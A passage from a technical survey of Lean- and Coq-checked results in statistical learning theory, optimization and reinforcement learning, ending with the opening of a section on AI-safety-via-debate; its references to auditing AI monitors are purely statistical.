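Yes-or-no verdicts do not, because they jump as the weights change. *StatsMLlib*, a Lean library that merges this group's code with a second group's, has a version for "pointwise separable" classes, which covers many of these cases. In such a class, each function only has to be the limit, at every x, of functions from one countable subset. For a monitor that flags every score at or above a threshold θ, rational thresholds rising towards θ are enough, because a score of at least θ is above all of them and the thresholds eventually exceed any lower score.

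The usual measure of size for a class of yes-or-no rules is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite and the class satisfies a measurability condition, then any learner that picks a rule from the class matching all its training labels is probably approximately correct (PAC). With enough data, its error is small with high probability, whatever the distribution. Without a measurability condition, this guarantee can fail. In *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 for which it does.

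The class that Campos and colleagues use contains the empty set, the whole interval from 0 to 1, and a long chain of nested sets that each have probability 0. The union Y of the chain is still so large that every measurable set containing it has probability 1. Suppose the true rule is "yes" everywhere. The learner sees n points labeled "yes" and, if they all lie in Y, answers with the first set in the chain that contains them. That set matches every label the learner saw, but it is wrong on new cases with probability 1, however large n is. An example from 1989 needed the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom of set theory, while Campos and colleagues need only the standard axioms. Their example shows what the theorem has to assume. It does not point to a danger for real models, because no such learner could run on a computer, which has finitely many states.

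Krapp and Wirth proposed in 2024 that the relevant quantities should be Borel measurable, which roughly means that countable operations can build the events from intervals. Gupta's *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) proved that a weaker assumption is enough. The event in the ghost-sample argument may differ from a Borel set, provided the difference lies inside a set of probability 0. This always holds if the rules have parameters in a well-behaved space and the verdict is jointly measurable in the parameter and the case.

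Gupta also gives a class that meets the new condition but not the old one, built from point functions like f_a above with a more carefully chosen A. The web page of Gupta's Lean library, *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, describes this as "correcting" Krapp and Wirth. That seems too strong, since their condition is sufficient, though stricter than necessary. Formalization shaped the result, because lemmas about Borel sets no longer applied and Gupta had to rework part of the integration argument with weaker lemmas.

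### Covering numbers and Dudley's theorem

For linear predictors the Rademacher complexity took only a few lines to calculate. For many other classes the usual approach is to count balls. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the class. An interval of length 1 needs 5 balls of radius 0.1 and 50 of radius 0.01. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, built this theory in about 30,000 lines of Lean, most of which an AI agent wrote to human plans. (This Zhang is not the author of the reinforcement-learning formalization.)

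Their main result about covering is Dudley's theorem. It concerns a family of random quantities X_t, one for each point t of a set, such that X_s − X_t is sub-Gaussian with constant σ²d(s,t)², where d is the distance. Nearby points therefore have similar values. The theorem bounds the expected supremum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_t X_t\Big] \le 12\sqrt2\,\sigma\int_0^D \sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon.$$

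D is an upper bound on the set's diameter, and X equals 0 at some reference point. The proof uses chaining, which covers the set with balls of radius D, then D/2, D/4 and so on, and reaches every point through a chain of ball centers, from coarse to fine. The expected maximum of N sub-Gaussian variables with constant τ² is at most τ√(2 ln N). Finer levels have more links, but these are shorter and have smaller τ. The integral bounds the sum over all levels.

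The constant here is 12√2, or about 17; textbooks often leave it unspecified. Zhang and colleagues kept it small by choosing each coarse center to be nearest to the next finer center instead of the final point. The link at radius ε then has length at most ε rather than 1.5ε.

The constant is still large. For example, let the set be the interval from 0 to 1 and let X_t = tZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The supremum is Z when Z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean is about 0.40. Dudley's integral is about 0.54, which gives a bound of about 9.1, more than twenty times the actual mean. The theorem is most useful for showing how complexity grows with the number of parameters or cases.

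Sonoda and colleagues' repository has its own version of Dudley's theorem. It applies only to Rademacher complexity on a given sample, but it covers the absolute values in the definition of Rₙ and connects directly to a generalization bound with a confidence level. The version in *AI4SLT* applies to any sub-Gaussian process, including one driven by normal noise, but it bounds a supremum without absolute values. When Zhang and colleagues need absolute values, they bound the positive and negative sides separately, which doubles the constant to 24√2.

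*StatsMLlib* includes Dudley's theorem in general and truncated forms. The truncated form stops the integral at a positive radius and adds a term for the remaining approximation error. This helps when N(ε) grows so quickly for small ε that the full integral is infinite.

### What localization gains

Localization can tighten a generalization bound by covering only models near the true function f\*, whereas a uniform bound must cover every model in the class, including terrible ones that training would never choose. Zhang and colleagues use localization for least-squares regression, where the data are yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ) + σwᵢ with independent standard normal noise wᵢ, and the learner picks the f̂ in the class that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Let δ² be the average of (f̂(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ))² over the sample.

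Because f̂ fits the noisy data at least as well as f\* does, a short calculation gives

$$\delta^2 \le \frac{2\sigma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big).$$

The right-hand side measures how well the error lines up with the noise. For linear predictors whose inputs span r dimensions, the average of the products is at most about δ√(r/n) for functions within distance δ of the truth, so δ² is at most about 2σδ√(r/n). Dividing by δ and squaring gives δ² ≤ 4σ²r/n. A uniform argument over all functions within distance 1 of the truth would give only δ² ≤ 2σ√(r/n), because it has no factor of δ to cancel. Quadrupling the data therefore cuts the localized bound on the squared error to a quarter but only halves the uniform one.

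The rigorous version has larger constants. The localized theorem in *AI4SLT* bounds the squared error by 16 times the square of a critical radius. Here that radius can be 2σ√(r/n), which gives a bound of 64σ²r/n.

| Sample size (r = 10, σ = 1) | Localized, with checked constants | Uniform, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00064 | 0.0063 |

At 10,000 cases localization gains nothing, but at a million it improves the bound tenfold.

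McDiarmid's inequality can't supply the confidence level here because normal noise is unbounded. Zhang and colleagues instead formalized Gaussian Lipschitz concentration. If f changes by at most L times the distance between its inputs, and X is a vector of independent standard normal variables, then

$$P\big(|f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. For example, the length of a vector of 10,000 independent standard normal variables averages about 100, and with 99% probability it lies within 3.3 of its mean. The proof starts from an inequality for coin tosses and uses the central limit theorem to extend it to normal variables. It then extends the result from smooth functions to all Lipschitz functions, a step that textbooks often skip.

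The group also had to state conditions in Lean that textbooks usually leave out. The localized theorem assumes that certain suprema are bounded and have finite means. Lean assigns the value 0 to an undefined integral, so without these assumptions a bound could look far better than it is. Anyone who applies the theorem to a new class has to prove the conditions for that class.

The headline result for linear regression needs careful reading as well. On paper, it says that the squared error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^{−C₂r}, for some constants C₁ and C₂. Simplified, the Lean statement has this shape:

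```lean
theorem linear_minimax_rate_rank (M : RegressionModel n X) … :
    ∃ C₁ C₂ : ℝ, C₁ > 0 ∧ C₂ > 0 ∧ …
```

The theorem introduces the constants C₁ and C₂ after the model M and the sample size n, so they may depend on both. As stated, the theorem establishes very little, because for any one model it holds with a large enough C₁ and a small enough C₂. The intended theorem, which has the same constants for every model and sample size, is probably easy to prove because the results that lead up to it have explicit constants.

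The regression theorem also measures error at the sample inputs. Bounding the error at new inputs takes a further step, for which the paper refers to a textbook.

The second regression result allows more features than cases, as long as the absolute values of the weights sum to at most R. With d features and n cases, the error is of order R√(ln d/n), so going from a thousand features to a million increases it by only about 41%.

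### VC dimension, PAC-Bayes and online learning

Gupta's *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* concentrates on which classes are learnable. Its central result is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, that a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The theorem assumes the weaker measurability condition described above. The proof that finite VC dimension implies learnability relies on a counting lemma. By this lemma, a class of VC dimension 1, such as the threshold rules, can label 10,000 points in at most 10,001 of the 2^10,000 conceivable ways. The ghost-sample argument reduces the problem to finitely many points, where an infinite class of finite VC dimension behaves like a fairly small finite one.

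The library has 354 theorems in 21,522 lines, with no `sorry`. They also cover online learning, where cases arrive one at a time and the learner tries to limit its total mistakes, and Gold-style learning, where the learner must eventually settle on the right answer. Thresholds on an interval, for example, are easy to learn from random samples but not online, where an adversary can always ask about a point between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes" and declare the learner's answer wrong. Gupta describes the measurability results in a preprint and checked the library with Comparator, a tool built to judge Lean proofs written with AI assistance.

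*FormalSLT* covers more of the bounds themselves, including VC, Rademacher and chaining results. Its most distinctive part is PAC-Bayes theory, which handles a randomized choice of model. The team fixes a distribution P over models before seeing the data, and afterwards picks any distribution Q it likes. In a standard form of the theorem, the margin for the average error under Q is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

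Suppose P is uniform over the 1,000 candidate monitors from the audit example. If Q puts all its probability on the best one, the KL divergence is ln 1,000 and the margin is about 0.029, a little worse than the 0.024 from dividing the failure probability among the monitors. If Q is uniform over the best 100, the margin falls to about 0.025. The main advantage is that P and Q can also range over infinitely many models.

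One of *FormalSLT*'s versions bases this margin on the observed variance instead, and it holds for all sample sizes from 2 upward at once. Covering all sample sizes at once matters if the audit team recalculates its bound every day as cases come in. An ordinary bound fails with probability at most 1% on any given day, but the chance that it fails on at least one day can be much higher.

Reviewers have seen only parts of *FormalSLT*. *From Agents to Axioms*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, describes how the project accepts AI-written proofs and reports that the library had 412 theorems and lemmas at the time. The showcase theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. COPA, a conference on prediction with confidence guarantees, accepted a poster on one of the library's sequential bounds. By contrast, the work of Bagnall and Stewart, Sonoda and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues appeared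 in the main programs of AAAI, ITP and ICML.

New learning theory has also begun to arrive with its Lean proof attached. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, studied classification with more than two labels. If the best classifier in the class has error rate L\*, they proved that the optimal excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^* d_N}{n}} + \frac{d_{DS}}{n},$$

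where d_N and d_DS are two multiclass relatives of the VC dimension. With both equal to 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.033 for large L\* and about 0.004 for L\* = 0.01. Earlier bounds gave about 0.033 in both cases. Li and colleagues had Lean check the main theorems before anyone could have relied on them.

| Bound | Main assumptions | Prover | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite number of models (Bagnall and Stewart) | Independent cases, weights with a fixed number of bits | Coq | 2019 |
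| Rademacher bound (Sonoda and colleagues) | Independent cases, bounded functions, countable class or continuity in separable parameters | Lean | 2026 |
| Dudley's theorem, general form (Zhang and colleagues) | Sub-Gaussian process with continuous paths, finite integral | Lean | 2026 |
| Least-squares rate (Zhang and colleagues) | Fixed inputs, independent normal noise, truth in the class | Lean | 2026 |
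| Finite VC dimension implies PAC learning (*Formal Learning Theory Kernel*) | Independent cases, true rule in the class, null-measurable event | Lean | 2026 |
| PAC-Bayes for all sample sizes (*FormalSLT*) | Independent cases, P fixed in advance | Lean | 2026 |
| Multiclass optimistic rate (Li and colleagues) | Independent cases, finitely many labels, measurability | Lean | 2026 |

Independence is hard to justify when a monitor watches an AI agent, because each action affects what happens next. *FormalSLT* has some results for this setting, including a bound on the average chance of an error over the steps so far, where the chance at each step is conditional on everything that came before. The bound allows Q to change as the data come in, but it doesn't cover the agent's future behavior.

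Bounds on long-run error need more assumptions about the process. One bound assumes a known process whose starting point matters less and less over time, as in the weather example. Another covers a process chosen from finitely many candidates using the data, but requires the run to visit every state in question.

The library's worked example is a queue with 24 states. The general method must divide its failure probability among 4,608 quantities. If the queue follows a particular one-parameter model, a much simpler calculation with a single statistic works, but the theorem assumes that the model holds.

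## What has been proved about training algorithms?

A uniform bound covers whichever model training produces, but it doesn't guarantee a good model, because that depends on the training algorithm. Proof assistants have checked convergence theorems for algorithms ranging from plain gradient descent to Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method.

### Gradient descent with exact gradients

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters x a short way against the gradient of the loss f, so that x_{k+1} = x_k − a∇f(x_k) for a step size a. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, proved how fast this works as part of Optlib, a Lean library for optimization. They assume that f is convex, so its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and L-smooth, which means that the gradient changes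 by at most L times the distance moved. If 0 < a ≤ 1/L and x\* is a minimum, then for every k ≥ 1

$$f(x_k)-f(x^*)\;\le\;\frac{\|x_0-x^*\|^2}{2ak}.$$

Suppose L = 10, a = 0.1 and the starting point is at distance 2 from x\*. After 100 steps the loss is at most 4/(2 · 0.1 · 100) = 0.2 above its minimum, and after 1,000 steps it is at most 0.02 above.

The proof uses each assumption once. Smoothness guarantees that a step lowers the loss by at least (a/2)‖∇f(x_k)‖². Convexity guarantees that f(x_k) − f(z) is at most ⟨∇f(x_k), x_k − z⟩ for any point z. Together they give

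$$f(x_{k+1})-f(z)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2a}\Big(\|x_k-z\|^2-\|x_{k+1}-z\|^2\Big).$$

Summing this over k steps cancels the intermediate distances and leaves at most ‖x₀ − z‖²/(2a). The loss never rises, so its last value is at most its average over the k steps, and dividing by k gives the bound.

The theorem does not require z to be a minimum. Li, Wang and colleagues noticed this because the formal proof never used that hypothesis. The stronger theorem helps when no minimum exists. For example, suppose people preferred answer a to answer b in every recorded comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss for the score difference x is ln(1 + e^{−x}), which keeps falling as x grows. Since L = 1/4, a step size of 4 is allowed. Starting from x = 0 and taking z = 6, the theorem bounds the loss after 1,000 steps by 0.0025 + 36/8,000, or about 0.007.

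Optlib also has a faster rate for strongly convex functions, which curve upward at least as much as (m/2)‖x‖² for some m > 0. With m = 1, L = 10 and a step of 2/11, the squared distance to the minimum shrinks by a third at every step, so 20 steps reduce it about 3,000-fold.

Without strong convexity, Nesterov's method has a better convergence rate than gradient descent because it extrapolates from the last two points before each step. Its bound is 2L‖x₀ − x\*‖²/(k + 1)², which is about 0.008 after 100 steps in the first example, compared with 0.2 for gradient descent. The paper's prose states this bound for any fixed step size up to 1/L, which can't be right because the algorithm barely moves when the step is tiny. The Lean theorem fixes the step at 1/L, where the bound holds.

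*Formalization of Algorithms for Optimization with Block Structures* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a later Optlib paper, covers the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which minimizes f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) subject to a linear constraint A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ = b. Each round minimizes over x₁, then over x₂, and then adjusts a penalty for violating the constraint. The paper proves that ADMM converges to an optimal solution if f₁ and f₂ are convex, A₁ and A₂ have full rank, each minimization has exactly one solution, and the step size for the penalty is below (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't show how many rounds are needed.

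The losses of neural networks are generally not convex. Li, Bai and colleagues also proved that, for some non-convex functions, a method that updates two blocks of variables in turn converges to a critical point, though that point could be a poor one. The proof assumes that the iterates stay bounded and that the function satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat it can be near its critical points. Conditions like these are hard to confirm in practice. LeanDojo's *Optimization Theory* remarks of a similar theorem that its conditions can't be inferred from a loss curve.

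### Why noisy steps can still converge

Developers rarely compute exact gradients. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few random cases, so each step contains noise. For example, the function f(x) = x²/2 has gradient x and its minimum at 0. If every observed gradient is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the step size is a constant 0.1, x never converges. In the long run its mean square is 0.1/1.9, so it is typically about 0.23 from the minimum.

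The usual remedy is to shrink the steps. In 1951 Robbins and Monro required step sizes aₙ with Σaₙ = ∞ and Σaₙ² < ∞. The first condition lets the steps add up to enough to reach the target from any starting point, and the second keeps the total variance of the noise finite. Step sizes of aₙ = 1/(n + 1) satisfy both conditions, and Vajjha and colleagues point out that the ordinary running average is a stochastic approximation algorithm with these steps. The audit team's observed error rate is an example, since each new case moves it by 1/(n + 1) of the difference between the new loss and the current average.

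A theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971 handles many such algorithms at once. Let zₙ ≥ 0 measure the error at time n, and let bₙ, cₙ and dₙ be non-negative quantities that depend only on what has happened by time n. Suppose that

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1}\mid \text{past}]\;\le\;(1+b_n)\,z_n+c_n-d_n,\qquad \sum b_n<\infty,\quad \sum c_n<\infty.$$

Then, with probability one, zₙ converges to a finite limit and Σdₙ is finite. The error may rise on average at some steps, but the allowed rises have a finite total. For the reinforcement-learning formalization, Zhang proved the special case

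$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1}\mid \text{past}]\;\le\;(1-a_n)\,z_n+C\,a_n^2,$$

where the aₙ satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions and the conclusion is that zₙ converges to 0.

To see why, let Wₙ = zₙ + C(aₙ² + aₙ₊₁² + …), which is zₙ plus all the rises still to come. The expected value of Wₙ₊₁, given the past, is at most Wₙ − aₙzₙ, so W never rises on average. Suppose W is a share price and a trader buys whenever it is below 1 and sells once it is above 2. Every completed trade earns at least 1. The price can't go below 0, so an unfinished trade loses at most 1. Nobody can expect a profit from a price that never rises on average, so the expected number of completed trades is at most 1. The price therefore can't swing between the two levels forever. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so W converges. The future rises shrink to zero, so zₙ converges too. The terms aₙzₙ also have a finite sum,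 since together they can't lower the expected price by more than its starting value. If zₙ converged to some c > 0, that sum would be infinite because Σaₙ is, so the limit must be 0.

In the SGD example, let zₙ = xₙ². Given the past, the expected value of the next square is (1 − aₙ)²xₙ² + aₙ², which is at most (1 − aₙ)xₙ² + aₙ² when aₙ ≤ 1. This is the special case with C = 1, so xₙ converges to the minimum with probability one.

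For a general convex loss, zₙ is the squared distance to a minimum x\*. If G² bounds the mean square of the noisy gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1}\mid \text{past}]\;\le\;z_n-2a_n\big(f(x_n)-f(x^*)\big)+a_n^2G^2.$$

The general theorem now implies that Σaₙ(f(xₙ) − f(x\*)) is finite. Because Σaₙ is infinite, the loss must come arbitrarily close to its minimum.

Both expectations rely on the noise having mean zero at xₙ. Papers usually assume this for every fixed x, but xₙ is random, and the assumption holds there only if the new sample is independent of the past. The audit has the same problem when a team picks the best of 1,000 monitors using the same cases it measures them on. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026), which describes a system of AI agents that formalizes optimization papers, gives the move from fixed x to random xₙ as a typical step that a published proof takes directly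 and a Lean proof has to justify with a separate lemma.

The Lean library ArtificialTheorems contains proofs of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem and the convergence of SGD. Its pseudonymous creator, GasStationManager, announced the proofs on a Lean forum in *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning* (2026). GasStationManager had not heard of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem before starting and used AI tools to make up for the missing expertise. The library keeps its theorem statements in separate files, and two programs check that each proof establishes exactly the listed statement, according to GasStationManager's *Updates*.

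The proofs are about real numbers, but computers train models with rounded ones. In the same forum thread, Eric Vergo described a small network, written entirely in Lean, that learned to recognize handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. Its three theorems about gradients depend on seven axioms and apply to an idealized version of the network, not to the rounded arithmetic the program uses.

### The earlier route through Dvoretzky's theorem

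The first machine-checked result of this kind used a theorem that Dvoretzky published in 1956. Vajjha and colleagues proved it in Coq in 2022, and Chevallier proved it in Isabelle in 2024. It covers any process of the form xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) + Wₙ, where Tₙ is the intended move and Wₙ is noise that has mean zero given the past and satisfies ΣE[Wₙ²] < ∞. The intended move must satisfy

$$|T_n(x_1,\dots,x_n)-x^*|\;\le\;\max\big(c_n,\;(1+b_n)|x_n-x^*|-d_n\big)$$

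with non-negative numbers such that cₙ → 0, Σbₙ < ∞ and Σdₙ = ∞. In other words, each move gets closer to x\* by dₙ, apart from a small allowed expansion, unless it lands within cₙ of x\*. The conclusion is that xₙ converges to x\* with probability one.

The SGD example fits with aₙ = 1/(n + 1), cₙ = 1/ln(n + 1), bₙ = 0 and dₙ = aₙcₙ. The intended move multiplies xₙ by 1 − aₙ. If |xₙ| is at least cₙ, this brings xₙ closer to 0 by at least aₙcₙ. Otherwise, the result stays within cₙ of 0. The sum of the dₙ is infinite, though the partial sums grow extremely slowly.

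Vajjha and colleagues also checked an extended version in which bₙ, cₙ and dₙ may be random. Dvoretzky required them to depend only on the past, but the proof never used this condition, so the Coq theorem omits it. Both versions cover only a single real number x, whereas a model has many parameters.

Dvoretzky's theorem can be used to prove the convergence of an older version of Q-learning, in which each entry's step size depends on how often the algorithm has visited that entry. Nobody has formalized that proof. Chevallier thought a formal proof for the modern version, which uses one step size for all entries, was also close. Zhang disagrees, because one would first have to prove that the step sizes at every entry add up to infinity. That requires a probability measure on infinite runs, which the Isabelle work doesn't have.

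### Q-learning by hand

In Q-learning an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It keeps a table with one number q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, with a reward k steps later counting γᵏ as much, for a discount factor γ below 1. After taking action A in state S, receiving reward R and reaching state S′, the agent changes one entry:

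$$q(S,A)\;\leftarrow\; q(S,A)+a_t\Big(R+\gamma\max_b q(S',b)-q(S,A)\Big).$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the target. Suppose there are two rooms, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying in room 2 gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and γ = 0.5. The correct value of staying in room 2 is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Moving from room 1 to room 2 is worth half of that, 1, and the other two actions are each worth 0.5. Every entry in the table starts at zero, and the step size is 1/(t + 2)^0.8.

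| t | What happens | Target | Step size | Updated entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays in room 2, earns 1 | 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 1 | 0.574 | q(2, stay) = 0.574 |
| 1 | Moves from room 2 to room 1, earns 0 | 0 + 0.5 · 0 = 0 | 0.415 | q(2, move) = 0 |
| 2 | Moves from room 1 to room 2, earns 0 | 0 + 0.5 · 0.574 = 0.287 | 0.330 | q(1, move) = 0.095 |

The third update raises the value of a move that earned no reward, because the table now has a positive value for the room the move leads to.

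Zhang proved that the whole table converges to the correct values, q\*, with probability one. There must be finitely many states and actions. The agent must choose its actions by a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the table. The resulting sequence of state–action pairs must be an irreducible and aperiodic Markov chain, so every pair is reachable from every other and the chain isn't locked into a fixed rhythm. Finally, the step size must be 1/(t + 2)^ν for some ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. In simplified Lean, the conclusion is

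```lean
∀ᵐ ω ∂μ, Tendsto (fun t => q t ω) atTop (𝓝 q_star)
```

where μ is the measure on infinite runs ω, and `∀ᵐ` means "for all runs except a set of probability 0".

Suppose the agent stays with probability 0.8 in either room. In the long run it spends half its time in each room, so each "stay" entry comes up 40% of the time and each "move" entry 10%. An average update therefore moves a "stay" entry 40% of the way to its target and a "move" entry 10%, multiplied by the step size. The targets are at most γ = 0.5 times as far from the correct values as the worst entry in the table. With step size 1, an average update would leave the worst error at no more than 1 − 0.1 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.95 times its old size. If the policy never tried some action, that factor would be 1 and the proof would fail.

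The Robbins–Siegmund argument needs an error measure with a gradient, but the largest error has no gradient where two entries' errors tie for largest. Zhang instead uses the p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the errors, which is smooth and close to the largest error when p is large. With four entries, the argument works if 0.95 · 4^{1/p} < 1, which holds for integers p ≥ 28.

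### From dependent samples to martingale noise

Successive updates in Q-learning are not independent. If the agent is in room 2 now, the probability that it will be there is 0.8 one step later, 0.68 two steps later, and 0.503 ten steps later. Given the past, the next update therefore differs on average from the long-run average update, so the noise doesn't have mean zero. This means it is not martingale noise, which the Robbins–Siegmund argument requires.

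Zhang gets around this with a technique by Qian and colleagues, which groups the updates into blocks and looks at the table only at the start of each block. Let q_m be the table at the start of block m, B_m the sum of the step sizes in the block, and g(q) the long-run average update. Then

$$q_{m+1}=q_m+B_m\,g(q_m)+e_1+e_2.$$

The term e₁ is the difference between what the block's updates would have been with the table held at q_m and their expected value at the start of the block. Its mean given the past is therefore zero, so it is martingale noise. The term e₂ contains everything else, including the effects of the chain's dependence on its state at the start of the block and of changes to the table during the block.

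The argument requires e₂ to be at most a constant times B_m². The changes to the table meet this condition automatically. The effect of the chain's starting room decays exponentially, so it contributes at most a constant times a single step size a_t. Blocks must therefore be long enough that a_t is at most a constant times B_m², but short enough that ΣB_m² stays finite.

If a_t is about t^{−ν}, the shortest suitable blocks have B_m of about t^{−ν/2}. The sum of the B_m² is then about the sum of t^{−ν} · t^{−ν/2} = t^{−3ν/2} over all steps. This is finite only if ν > 2/3, which is where the 2/3 comes from. With ν = 0.8, a block around step 10,000 has about 40 updates, and by its end the influence of the starting room has fallen to about one part in a billion.

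The limit of 2/3 comes from the proof rather than from Q-learning itself. For independent samples, Zhang's theorem allows any step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, including those with ν between 1/2 and 2/3.

The hardest part to formalize was the fact that the expected update three steps ahead is the average of the possible updates, weighted by the chain's three-step probabilities. People would write this down without comment, but proving the general version took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, because Lean defines both the conditional expectation and the measure on infinite runs very abstractly.

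### Temporal-difference learning

The same framework covers linear temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates how much reward a given policy will earn. It describes each state by a list of features x(s) and estimates the state's value as ⟨x(s), w⟩. The update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+a_t\Big(r(S_t)+\gamma\langle x(S_{t+1}),w_t\rangle-\langle x(S_t),w_t\rangle\Big)\,x(S_t),$$

where r(s) is the policy's average reward in state s. Under the same conditions on the chain and the step sizes, and if no feature is a linear combination of the others, w converges with probability one to a particular w\*, the TD fixed point.

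The limit may be a bad estimate. In the two-room example, the policy that stays with probability 0.8 has true values of about 0.23 in room 1 and 1.37 in room 2. If the only feature is the room number, the estimate for room 2 is always twice the estimate for room 1, and the theorem gives w\* = 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. The estimates then converge to about 0.62 for room 1, which is nearly three times the true value, and 1.23 for room 2.

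Zhang's work has since appeared in the Reinforcement Learning Journal. The library, *RL Theory in Lean*, has separate theorems for independent and Markovian samples, but none of them gives a convergence rate. Zhang expects rates to follow from the same recursive inequality without much difficulty, but has not formalized them.

### How far this is from training a language model

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of answers that earned a high reward.

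| | Zhang's Q-learning theorem | Policy-gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | One fixed policy | The current model, which changes with every update |
| What the algorithm adjusts | A separate number for each state and action | Weights that all answers share |
| Length of the run | Infinite, with steps that shrink at a set rate | Finite |

The first row matters most to Zhang, who expects policy-gradient methods to require major changes to the framework. The Q-learning proof relies on a single long-run distribution in which every action keeps occurring. When the policy is learning, this distribution shifts with each update, and some actions may become very rare. The second row is also a serious obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers, too many to store in a table or visit one by one.

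The language-model setting is easier in one respect, because the noise already has mean zero given the past if the model answers a fresh random prompt each time and developers use each answer for only one update. But the objective isn't convex in the weights, so a Robbins–Siegmund argument would probably show only that the gradient comes close to zero, not that the policy is good. No policy-gradient method appears to have a machine-checked convergence proof yet.

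In a bandit problem, the algorithm chooses its own data. The problem has a single state and several actions with unknown average rewards. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Degenne and Rauber's *Bandit algorithms in Lean* proves regret bounds for two standard algorithms, Explore-Then-Commit and UCB. A wider library, Lean Machine Learning, now includes both. Faber's *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (2025) verifies UCB in Isabelle.

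Explore-Then-Commit tries every action m times and then sticks with the one that did best. Suppose two actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time, m is 1,000 and there are 100,000 rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of committing to the worse action is at most e^{−10}, about 0.00005. The regret is therefore about 100 successes, nearly all from the trial phase, compared with the 60,000 expected from always taking the better action. UCB avoids a separate trial phase by always taking the action whose reward could plausibly be highest.

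In a contextual bandit, the reward also depends on features of the situation, much as a reward model's score depends on the prompt. A materials-science paper, *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026), includes a Lean proof that regret grows no faster than d√(T log T) over T rounds with d features. The Lean code contains no `sorry`, but it adds 12 axioms about matrices. These are standard results, so the bound probably holds.

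Progress on convergence rates has been much faster. Wang and colleagues report that by September 2026 *ProofLoom* had formalized 33 results on stochastic optimization in 490,693 lines of Lean, with no `sorry`. They include results on AMSGrad, a variant of the widely used optimizer Adam, and on several methods for non-convex losses. Human graders rated 15 of the formalizations at 6.3 to 6.4 out of 7 on average, on a scale where a 6 still allows a few hidden assumptions. Some 2026 papers also include Lean proofs of their new theorems. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) does so for smooth convex losses, and *No Universal Remainder Rate for Chambolle-Dossal Acceleration* (2026) and *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) do so for accelerated gradient methods.

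One of *ProofLoom*'s formalizations exposed a gap in the proof of a well-known result about sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low nearby. The 2021 SAM paper gives a PAC-Bayes bound on how well such weights generalize. The theorem assumes that random changes of size ρ to the weights don't lower the expected loss on average, but the proof uses this assumption at a smaller size σ, where it can fail. Wang and colleagues give an example with a single weight x and loss 0.5 − 0.2 cos x + 0.1 cos 2x. The loss is 0.4 at x = 0. Random changes of size ρ = 2 raise the average loss to 0.473, but changes of size σ ≈ 0.75 lower it to 0.382. Their corrected theorem makes the assumption at the smaller size.

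## Which guarantees from alignment research itself have been checked?

Alignment researchers borrowed most of the checked theorems described so far from learning theory and optimization. Few of the theorems they proved themselves have machine-checked proofs. The main exception concerns debate between two AI systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) comes with a Lean proof of a central theorem.

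### Two provers and a random oracle

One of the paper's examples is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, and analyze the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgment, and asking people about every study may be impractical. So two AI provers, whom the Lean code calls Alice and Bob, debate the result before a verifier, Vera. Alice claims that following the instructions would give the answer "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this.

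In the mathematical model, the instructions are a machine M that runs for T steps and writes one bit at each step. M can also send yes-or-no questions to an oracle O, a black box that stands for human judgment. Two people may answer the same question differently, so the oracle is random, and each question z has some probability of a "yes".

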